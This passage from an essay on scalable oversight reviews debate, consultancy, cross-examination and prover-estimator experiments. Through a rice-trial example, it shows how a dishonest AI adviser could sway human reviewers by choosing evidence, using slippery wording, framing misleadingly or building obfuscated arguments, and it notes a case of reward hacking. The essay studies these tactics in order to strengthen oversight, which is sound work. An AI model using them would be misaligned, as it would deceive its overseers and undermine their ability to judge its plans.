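|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People playing a role | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

Revealing facts at random would have succeeded at most about 7.5% of the time. Each figure in the first row comes from about 200 games, but those in the other rows come from far fewer, and the 94% comes from only 18. Moore and colleagues also discarded nearly half of the games with human targets because the target's first choice did not match the recorded values.

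Against the program, persuaders could win only by picking the right facts. o3 did this much better than people when it was told about its target, but no better than chance when it had to find out for itself. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. Against human targets, o3 did well even without being told about them, but mostly not by picking the right facts. Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after the same conversations with role-players. In the games where o3 was not told about the target, it would have won only 2% instead of 51%. Human targets volunteered what they knew and cared about, and they may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good to them. Their choices almost never served their assigned values worse than the program's would have, so they were not simply being foolish.

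An AI that wants to mislead its reviewers by choosing what they see can therefore use information about them. The foundation can withhold some of this information, such as the reviewers' names and past answers, but the benefit may be small. An AI trained on several hundred earlier reviews already knows a good deal about what reviewers know and care about, and we can't infer much about later models from o3's failure to ask the right questions.

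### Judges who see only a part

The digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, in which two players reveal pixels to a weak classifier, gave the players the fullest knowledge of a judge that anyone could have. Before each move, a player simulated 10,000 continuations of the game and scored them with the judge itself. The experiment is easy to misremember as a comparison between one adviser and two. In fact it had no condition with a lone adviser, honest or lying, so it cannot tell us how far a single liar would have dragged the classifier down. Irving and colleagues compared randomly chosen pixels with two versions of a debate between an honest player and a liar, using four pixels or six:

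| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures show how often the judge chose the true digit, averaged over games in which the honest player moved first and games in which the liar did. In the middle version, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. Moving second was a great advantage in this version. With four pixels and the honest player going first, the judge was right only 51.0% of the time, hardly better than with random pixels.

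In the last column, the liar had to name its digit before anyone revealed a pixel. It could still pick the most promising lie, since Irving and colleagues played out all nine and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded. But the honest player now knew which lie to refute and could choose every pixel to refute it. With four pixels, the two versions differ by about 25 points, which is more than the gain from having a debate at all. This suggests a rule the foundation could easily adopt: the AI should state its conclusion before anyone chooses the evidence for it. The rule helps most when someone on the other side can make use of knowing the conclusion.

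Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested a lone adviser, with people in every role. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story she had not read. In the "consultancy" setup, a single adviser who had read the story argued for one answer, which was right half the time. In a debate, two advisers each argued for a different answer. Advisers could say what they liked and reveal short passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge asked questions and stopped when she had heard enough.

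Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues read the consultancies that had ended in a wrong verdict. In 52% of them, or about 13 of 25, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. The sample is too small for the exact share to mean much, but this was by far the most common kind of error.

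Judges in consultancies saw more of the story than judges in debates, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%, and took longer to decide. Lone advisers quoted more, probably because judges had no reason to take their word. A reviewer who asks the AI for more evidence may get much more and still not see the passage that matters. Some judges did get the key passage by careful questioning, but this is easier with a short story than with the literature on rice.

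The experiment also tested GPT-4, then among the strongest models, as an adviser. Judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), because it lied so clumsily that they could tell. With GPT-4 advising, debate was no better than consultancy. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the human advisers, many of them from a university debating team, are a better model of what reviewers now face. Comparing the human advisers with GPT-4 suggests that consultancy gets worse as advisers get better.

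All of these judges came to the stories without an opinion. People who already have one might be harder to mislead. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports on judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 when they assessed claims about it. Starting with the right answer gave judges only limited protection from a single persuasive adviser. Among those with mainstream views, 22.9% of judgments went from right to wrong after a consultancy, compared with 8.6% after a debate. Consultancy also made these judges more confident in answers that were wrong both before and after.

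### When reviewers can look things up

The judges in those stories could not open the book, but a real reviewer can usually search for evidence herself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that being able to search often doesn't end the adviser's control over the evidence.

In their main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, a participant first said how likely each answer was, then read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew only that it was usually but not always right. They then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online, without using any other AI, and gave a final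 probability.

On average, participants were more confident in the AI's answer after researching it than before, even when the answer was wrong. The same was true of a later group who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. The research had some value, since it raised confidence less in wrong answers than in right ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became surer of the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, a wrong answer about surgery may contain ten correct statements about anatomy, and a person who looks up those ten will feel that she has checked the answer.

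Participants in this procedure recorded their own judgments before seeing the AI's reasoning, as Tan and colleagues advise for peer review, but this did not prevent the effect. However, they were not experts, and their first judgments were probably little better than guesses. An agronomist with a firm view of her own has a stronger basis for resisting the AI's reasoning.

Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its own answer, so an AI chose which parts of its work people would examine. The list did not improve accuracy overall. Participants were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it, and in the first of the two groups that Recchia and colleagues recruited, people with the list did slightly but significantly worse. No deception was involved, but experts who read the suggestions thought that only about 40% were likely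 to lead a non-expert to anything useful, and participants may have spent their twenty minutes on the others.

A separate group of ten people did the same research without help from AI. They were right 73% of the time on average, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Two others did very badly, and the group is too small to tell us much. Still, a person who accepted the AI's answer every time would have scored 75%, and none of the assisted groups did better than that.

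Recchia and colleagues caution that their results concern only simple procedures and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. But they also worry that reviewers who know or can guess the AI's conclusion may lean towards it before any safeguard takes effect, and this worry applies directly to the foundation. Its reviewers will often be able to guess, because an AI seldom sends twenty questions about a plan it has already rejected.

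### An adviser on the other side

A lone adviser can leave things out because nobody else knows about them. The obvious remedy is to add an opponent who does. Suppose that, in the prosecutor's example, a defence lawyer may commission any further investigation after the prosecutor has finished. The prosecutor again delivers 60 defendants, half of them guilty. The lawyer could order an investigation that proves the guilt of just one of them and reveals nothing about the rest. Of the remaining 59, 29 are guilty, so each is now slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, and the judge acquits them all.

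The lawyer's evidence is as selective as the prosecutor's, and the judge ends up letting 29 guilty people go. Further evidence can change any belief short of certainty, so the lawyer can exploit any doubt the prosecutor leaves about a defendant. If the prosecutor expects this, his best choice is a conclusive investigation, after which the judge convicts exactly the 30 who are guilty. The threat of a reply produces the full truth here, provided that the opponent can investigate anything and the first adviser expects a reply.

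Evidence from human judges is more modest. In a smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Those who had read both sides were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But reading both sides made people more accurate on questions where the model's first answer was wrong, which is where reviewers most need help. Because such questions are a minority, a benefit there can easily be too small to see in the average.

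Michael and colleagues' version of consultancy may make debate look better than it is, because the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Open consultancy, which lets the adviser argue for the answer it believes, is a fairer comparison. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) made that comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using language models in every role. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic first said whether it agreed with the solution, and why.

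Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions rose by 14 to 16 percentage points, although on one pair the gain shrank to about 7 under simpler instructions. Judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs the critic made no difference. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarizing it. In one of the pairs that failed, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a foundation could test both conditions on old cases before relying on a critic.

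They also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and that further rounds of argument added nothing. Hearing an opponent would therefore take little time. The finding may not hold when evidence is hidden, because these judges could see the whole problem and solution and check objections themselves. In the debates about science-fiction stories, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's claims. A reviewer who depends on the advisers for her evidence should probably hear at least one reply.

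An opponent can supply missing evidence only if it has access to that evidence. Both debaters in these experiments had read the whole story or seen the whole image. If the first AI ran all the searches and kept the notes, a critic given only its report can object to the reasoning but cannot produce the four missing trials. Irving and colleagues add that debate works only if the advisers cannot fake the material they reveal, since arguing about a coin toss that nobody will ever uncover is useless. The critic therefore needs its own access to the sources, and the reviewer needs a way to confirm that a quotation or figure is genuine.

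An opponent with full access to the evidence can still miss what matters. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, even though the debaters were skilled and had the text in front of them. A critic that is a copy of the first AI, trained on the same approvals, may well overlook drainage for the same reasons. A different model, or a person who works on coastal farms, would be a better critic.

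The opponent also needs a say in the selection. If it may speak only about the twenty questions the AI escalated, it can correct the context of each one but can't raise the drainage question the AI kept back. The foundation could let the opponent choose five of the twenty. The reviewers would then spend a quarter of their time on what a well-informed critic considers the weakest parts of the plan.

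Where no good opponent is available, reviewers can take over some of the selection. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) keep the single adviser but let the human decide what to check. The human accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks, however persuasive the AI's answers are. For example, an AI might claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks requirements at random, compares them with the records, and rejects the schedule if any check fails. Some of the choices have to be random, with probabilities fixed in advance, because otherwise the AI's answers could steer the organizer towards the sound parts of the schedule.

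A few random checks will probably miss a single fault, as with a lottery over the rice plan's leaves. More checks would improve the odds, but each one gives the organizer another chance to reject a sound schedule by mistake. If she makes that mistake on 2% of checks, a perfect schedule will fail a review of twenty checks about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea only with language models on both sides, so nobody yet knows how often human reviewers would make such mistakes. The method also assumes a complete list of requirements. The organizer can write one for a schedule, but a list for the rice trial would be complete only if it included drainage.

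## Choosing the words: human-judged debates at OpenAI and a test for contradictory approvals

Suppose the drainage question does reach an agronomist, with summaries of all six trials attached and an opponent ready to object. The AI can still influence her answer if it writes the question. It could ask whether the station is a "suitable site" instead of whether its yields will predict yields on coastal farms. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI watched people exploit wording like this in debates, and kept changing the rules to stop them.

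### Two experts, one of them dishonest

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which people played the AIs. Two debaters who understood physics argued about a puzzle before a judge who didn't, with one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one. Most of the puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but confuse most people. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. If laypeople could not get honest answers out of physicists, they would probably have trouble getting them out of a very capable AI.

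At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of whatever they liked, and online workers judged the transcripts. These debates didn't work reliably. The team suspected that the judges were the problem, but the debates were still unreliable with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

One problem was evasion. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question to change the subject. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

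In a subtler tactic, the dishonest debater framed the whole discussion by breaking the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. If this came across well, the honest debater could only attack it. An AI that wanted the rice trial funded could do the same by treating the decision as a question of whether the team can run a good experiment, and it could then make only true claims about the plots, the staff and the budget.

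The team responded with a stricter format. Both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, each in two to four short claims, and then objected to each other's. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and this continued until a claim was small enough for the judge to settle. The judge's decision on that claim decided the whole debate. This format made evasion harder, but it also made misleading frameworks harder to attack, because an honest debater had to dispute a particular claim and could find that all of them were true.

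*Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes a remedy called meta-debate. Each round includes an extra question: given the questions and answers in this round, which overall answer is better? The honest debater can choose to argue about that. In the rice debate, she could accept every claim about the team and the budget but dispute that they add up to a reason to fund the trial, which would let her bring up drainage.

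They also began asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of whether a claim was true. Some claims are awkward to call true or false, such as "The king of France is bald" when France has no king. Under the new rule, one debater might answer that the station is suitable, and the other that it is suitable for a controlled trial but unlike the farms. The judge can prefer the second answer without having to call the first one false.

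Barnes and Christiano scored debaters' probabilities with a formula that penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that honest estimates do best on average. If the judge instead rewarded whoever turned out to be closer, a dishonest debater could win by exaggerating. For a claim with a 98% chance of being true, a debater who said 99.99% would beat an honest one who said 98% in 98% of cases.

### The iceberg

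Ambiguity was the hardest tactic to stop. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. When the air escapes, the water level barely changes, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

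Some invented numbers show what is wrong with this. Suppose the iceberg consists of 100 litres of ice, weighing 92 kilograms, and a 20-litre bubble below the waterline. It has to push aside 92 litres of water to float. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice settles lower:

| Litres below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 72 | 92 |
| Air | 20 | 0 |
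| Ice and air together | 92 | 92 |

The argument's first step is that the iceberg's displacement increases, and its second is that such an increase makes the water spill over. The first step is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, while the second is true, for a full tub, if it means the ice and the air together. Neither meaning makes both steps true, but the dishonest debater could choose a meaning after seeing which step the honest debater had attacked.

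The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but she had only 250 characters, and the judge had to compare two parts of the argument to follow her. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably. They also couldn't tell judges to punish ambiguity, because honest debaters were ambiguous at that length too. They noticed more possible readings of the phrase, such as whether displacement includes displaced air. Volume and displacement are fairly easy ideas, and the team expected much worse trouble with unfamiliar ones.

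Splitting a large question into small ones creates ambiguity of this kind, because each piece loses its context. One of the foundation's reviewers might agree that the station is a "suitable" site, taking the word to mean that it has level, uniform plots. Another might agree that trials at "suitable" sites predict yields on farms, taking it to mean that the sites resemble the farms. The AI could combine the two answers into a case for the trial, and neither reviewer would see that they had used the word differently.

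### Cross-examination

Barnes first considered making debaters write down, before the debate began, every claim they might need. She told Filan this was hopeless because a debate can go in too many directions. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that has no information about what happened later.

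This is easy to do with an AI. The organizers save a copy of the model whenever it makes a statement. If the other side later wants to know what a term meant, it asks the copy, which has not seen the rest of the debate and so cannot tell which answer would be convenient. For the iceberg, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" included the air. There are three possibilities:

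- If the copy usually says that it meant only the ice, the honest debater attacks the second step, since more ice under water doesn't mean that more water is pushed aside.
- If it usually says that it meant the ice and the air, she attacks the first step, since the total doesn't increase.
- If it won't answer, she rephrases the question, and if that fails she shows the judge the evasive reply.

She can ask the same question about ten times and quote whichever reply she likes, so a copy that answers at random will soon contradict itself. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes up little of the judge's time.

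In an idealized model where the debaters have unlimited computing power, ordinary debate can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. The practical evidence is informal; Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed promising in several examples.

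The researchers couldn't copy people, so they approximated copying in two ways. In one version, if a debater gave an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the two sides could go back to that point and replay the debate with the meaning settled. In another, debaters worked in teams of two, and a partner who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement had to say what it meant, which gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes.

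The foundation could save a copy of its AI when it writes "suitable site" and ask the copy what the phrase means. Somebody would have to think of asking, though. In the OpenAI scheme, the questioner is a copy of the same model as the debater it questions and is supposed to know everything the other knows, including which terms are slippery. A busy programme officer at the foundation may see nothing odd about the word "suitable". (The UK AI Security Institute has also studied cross-examination as a way to limit the effects of human error.)

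### Flaws that neither side can find

With these rules in place, a dishonest debater could still build an argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, though neither could find it. The team called these obfuscated arguments and could not fix the problem.

Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. She was pretty sure this was wrong but couldn't say why. Under the rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

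Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody knows which. The debater can split each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. Each round doubles the number of claims, and still only one is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, about as many as the leaves in the foundation's tree. Checking twenty of them at random would have about a 2% chance of finding the false one.

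The honest debater can say only that each claim has a small chance of being wrong and that one of them must be. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, an opponent who insists that it contains a mistake somewhere, and checks that almost always come out fine. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics puzzles, one had about 30 claims when it was less than half done.

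Iterated amplification has the same weakness, as Barnes explained in reply to a comment. A model can split a question into subquestions that it doesn't know how to answer, and an overseer may be unable to tell this from a good split without expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only where random checks would probably find the flaws, because the argument is small or because it would take many mistakes to overturn it. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments. Their evidence was limited. Barnes told Filan that they had written a number of obfuscated arguments and judged by eye that the method would work in general. Barnes added that other people should not necessarily be convinced.

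### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer. In its protocol, the second AI only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw.

The first AI, the prover, splits its argument into a few claims. The second, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability. The prover then picks one claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it into smaller claims. If the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims imply that its earlier one was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the gap. If they imply the opposite, the prover loses points. The estimator's score is always the negative of the prover's. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and that judgment replaces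 the estimator's next set of probabilities.

Suppose the prover makes five claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can identify it. The estimator gives each claim an 80% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and challenges 80% as too low, and a person then judges the claim, the prover gains 0.2 points four times in five and loses 0.8 points one time in five, for an average of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Challenging 80% as too high also averages zero. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument, even though nobody has found the mistake.

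Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can hold the prover's average gain close to zero while using only moderately more computation. The bound on the estimator's computation grows quickly, however, with the number of claims the prover makes at a time, *q*. It contains the factor 2³*ᑫ*, which is about 33,000 for five claims and a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it constructs one by a procedure that needs the true answers, so anyone using the protocol would have to hope that training finds one.

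Honest provers pay for this protection. If all five claims are true, the estimator can still put each at 80% and insist that one of them is false. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 20 points off on each claim, so the prover has little to win by pointing at any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if it can answer all the claims itself and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. (They use the letter ρ here for a measure of sensitivity, and it has nothing to do with the rate of an audit.)

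In a chain of 100 claims that must all be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each could be enough to make the conclusion false. If the conclusion is instead that most of 100 studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, about a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. ρ is then only about 4, and would be the same for a thousand studies. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover shrinks as ρ grows and with every layer of the argument, so a correct argument that relies on a long chain may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since their protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones.

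The rice plan contains both kinds of argument. Several independent comparisons of stations and farms could support a stable conclusion about whether yields carry over. The case for funding as a whole is closer to a chain, since the trial fails if it has too few plots, uses the wrong soil, or runs out of money.

Brown-Cohen and Irving also summarized the protocol in a post, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and Barnes commented on it at length. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The difficulty had always been to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the protocol solved this for the examples she and Christiano had given. On her reading, it ruled out any argument in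 which errors can accumulate. She called the paper's title a bit misleading, and Irving agreed. But Barnes also thought that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, in which case obfuscation could be less common than she had feared.

A 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the first version's definition of stability. The theorem still requires stable arguments, and nobody knows how often real questions have them.

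Irving explained in the same discussion that the two AIs also need similar knowledge and abilities, because otherwise a prover that knew where the flaw was could lead the debate away from it. Cross-examination also works best between copies of one model. If the foundation uses a different model as its critic to avoid shared blind spots, it therefore loses some of the theoretical support for both methods.

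Early experiments with trained models have had mixed results. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on questions about long texts with checkable answers. They report that the incentives failed even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. Results for simpler forms of debate are more encouraging. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, using another language model's approval as the reward. The approval kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. The judge was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how human judges would have done.

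The prover still chooses how to word the claims. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy-sounding claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. The prover could then word claims to make people's answers contradict one another, and the estimator would lose points either for disagreeing with people or for being inconsistent. Irving replied that systematic bias of this kind can break the scheme.

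### Arguing for both answers

Tor Økland Barstad has proposed a test of how far an AI can sway its reviewers, in which AIs argue for contradictory conclusions to see whether both win approval. An AI sets out its case as an argument network. Each node is either an assumption or one small step of reasoning, and the conclusions of some nodes serve as assumptions for others. A reviewer judges one node at a time, ideally without knowing what the whole argument is about. Since a large network could have far more nodes than people can read, other systems predict how reviewers would answer, and people judge only a few nodes or none. A rule then combines the answers into a score for the whole network.

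Suppose the foundation scores a network by multiplying together the shares of reviewers who would accept each node, and the network passes if it scores at least 0.8. One AI has to argue that the rice trial will show how the rice performs on coastal farms, and a rival has to argue that it won't.

| Conclusion | First node | Second node | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial will show it | The station is a suitable site (95%) | Trials at suitable sites show how a variety performs on farms (92%) | 0.87 |
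| The trial won't show it | The station drains well and the farms don't (97%) | Yields on well-drained land don't predict yields on badly drained land (90%) | 0.87 |

Both networks pass, but they can't both be right, so the foundation has learned that an AI can get at least one false conclusion through this process, even if nobody yet knows which. Barstad calls this freedom "wiggle room" and wants to reward AIs for exposing it.

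Comparing the two networks also helps to find the cause, here the word "suitable". Suppose the foundation requires one written definition for each term, shown with every node that uses it. If "suitable" means having uniform plots and good records, 95% of reviewers still accept the first node but perhaps only 40% accept the second, and the score falls to 0.38. If it means resembling the farms, perhaps 20% accept the first node and 92% the second, for a score of 0.18. Only the rival's network now passes. The foundation can then have the AIs work on other pairs of conclusions until they find no more contradictions.

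Passing the test doesn't prove that the approved conclusions are true. If nearly all reviewers share a false belief, an AI may win approval for the false conclusion and not for the true one. Reviewers who had never heard of the drainage problem and saw no reason to care about it might reject the rival's second node, and the contradiction would disappear. A rule that rejected every network would also pass. So would a rule that gave high scores only to conclusions its author liked, which matters because Barstad also wants AIs to help design the rules. He would restrict the information such rules can use. For example, the part that scores the whole network would not be given the network's topic.

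The test also depends on the AIs trying equally hard on both sides. If they could argue for either answer but made a weak case for one, the process would look more reliable than it is. Barstad says the AIs must earnestly try to maximize their score on every request, but leaves open how to ensure this. The predictions are another weak point, because an AI could search thousands of wordings for one that the predictor wrongly expects people to accept. He suggests trusting predictions only where several differently built systems agree. He presents no experiments and describes the scheme as intended for future systems with superhuman abilities.

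A foundation could try a cruder version now by giving its AI an old plan and asking for twenty truthful questions that would lead reviewers to approve it, then twenty that would lead them to reject it. Each set would go to one of two similar panels. If both sets worked, the foundation would know that approval by its usual process is weak evidence that a plan is good. It would learn much less if only one set worked.

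### Having someone else write the question

Independent framing goes further than testing the AI's wording by taking the job of wording questions away from the AI. The simplest form is to have a person with no stake in the answer write or rewrite them. Barnes and Christiano used such a person, called a question-definer, to settle what a physics puzzle meant. The question-definer needed to know no more physics than a judge, and could read other puzzles of the same type to learn their usual assumptions. Because the question-definer did not see the debate or know the answer, they would not know which reading helped which side, and could favour one only by accident.

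The debate reports do not measure how much the question-definer improved judges' accuracy. The question-definer also settled only the meaning of the original question. The debaters still worded all the claims beneath it, where the phrase "the iceberg's displacement" appeared. The foundation would need someone to reword the leaves as well, which is feasible with only twenty questions per plan. The rewriter should not know what the AI recommends, and the AI should not be able to reject a rewording, though it could point out a factual mistake in one.

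Fixed templates take less human effort, because people write them once. Barstad suggests a short list of permitted forms in which the AI fills in only the blanks. One of his examples is the classical pattern "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, so Socrates is mortal". But an AI could fill in the same pattern with "The station is a suitable site" and "All suitable sites predict farm yields". The form would be valid, but "suitable" could mean something different in each line, so a template also needs fixed definitions.

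The OpenAI debates provide some mixed evidence about fixed formats. Short claims and a set order of moves were meant to stop debaters from dodging questions, but the rigid formats exposed the problem of ambiguity. A tight character limit leaves little room to define a term exactly. The foundation should probably restrict the form of a question more than the length of its definitions.

A third approach is to word the same question differently for different reviewers. Barstad notes that "Do you agree that…?" can be a leading question and that reviewers need not all get the same version. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' report suggested something similar for cross-examination, asking one copy whether a statement is true and another whether it is false, so that habitually saying yes gains nothing. Neither Barstad nor the commenter reported a test of the idea. In the rice case, half the agronomists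 might get the question about a "suitable site" and the other half the one about yields on coastal farms. If their answers differed greatly, the foundation would know that the wording matters, but not which wording to trust. The AI shouldn't write all the versions, because it could give them all the same slant. Each extra version also takes more of the reviewers' time or leaves fewer people answering each one.

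All three methods let the AI control which facts people see if it supplies the material that they put into words. Suppose it tells the rewriter that the station has forty level plots, reliable irrigation and ten years of records, and asks for a neutral question about the site. The rewriter may write a fair question about whether forty plots are enough, but she will not ask whether the station resembles the farms unless she has some reason to think it might not. Asking for several wordings would only give the foundation several fair questions about the plots, and two AIs arguing for opposite conclusions from the same summary might never mention drainage either. The rewriter therefore needs to read the research plan itself, and preferably talk to somebody who has farmed on the coast.

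## Sending people the cases an AI is unsure of: fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Rewording a question helps only if a reviewer sees it. A natural way to choose what reviewers see is to let the AI settle the cases it is sure of and send people the rest. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this on fact-checking, with an AI that had nothing to gain from any particular answer. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but people never saw more than half of the AI's mistakes.

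### How the fact-checker chose

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, might be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority judgment as correct.

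The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that Google has since replaced. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and threw out the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.61.

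People recruited online also rated all the sentences, without help from the AI. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Jain and colleagues then kept the AI's answer when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. This combination was right 89.3% of the time. It beat the AI alone because the AI got 60.5% of those 280 sentences right, while people got 71.3%.

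The researchers picked 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain did not depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

### What to show the people

In a talk before the results were in, Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, described a way that AI help can mislead its designers. It may raise people's average accuracy while making them worse on the cases the AI gets wrong, which are the ones where a human opinion is most useful. The team therefore gave separate groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output and compared their accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. These are the results for individual people on the 280 uncertain sentences:

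| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on it too much. When it was wrong, they did worse than if they had tossed a coin, even though every version of the help came with a warning that it could be misleading. People who saw the overall verdict and a confidence score, but no evidence, also did significantly worse when the AI was wrong. The verdict alone seemed to do some harm, but the difference could be due to chance.

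Search results and quotations were the only form of help that made people more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. This fits the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found in people who already knew an AI's answer. Showing people an argument for each verdict avoided overreliance but produced the lowest average accuracy, 64.9%. That version had twice as much text as any other, and people may have ignored it. Offering a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

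When more people rated each sentence, a majority vote among those who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, raising the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the researchers had let all earlier participants take part again. In a later round, people working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and the combined system reached 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the full output with its confidence score made people significantly less accurate.

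The foundation could follow this example by giving its agronomists quotations and sources without the AI's conclusion. The AI would still choose the quotations, and the foundation would need to repeat the test as the agronomists gained experience.

### When a human answer is worth having

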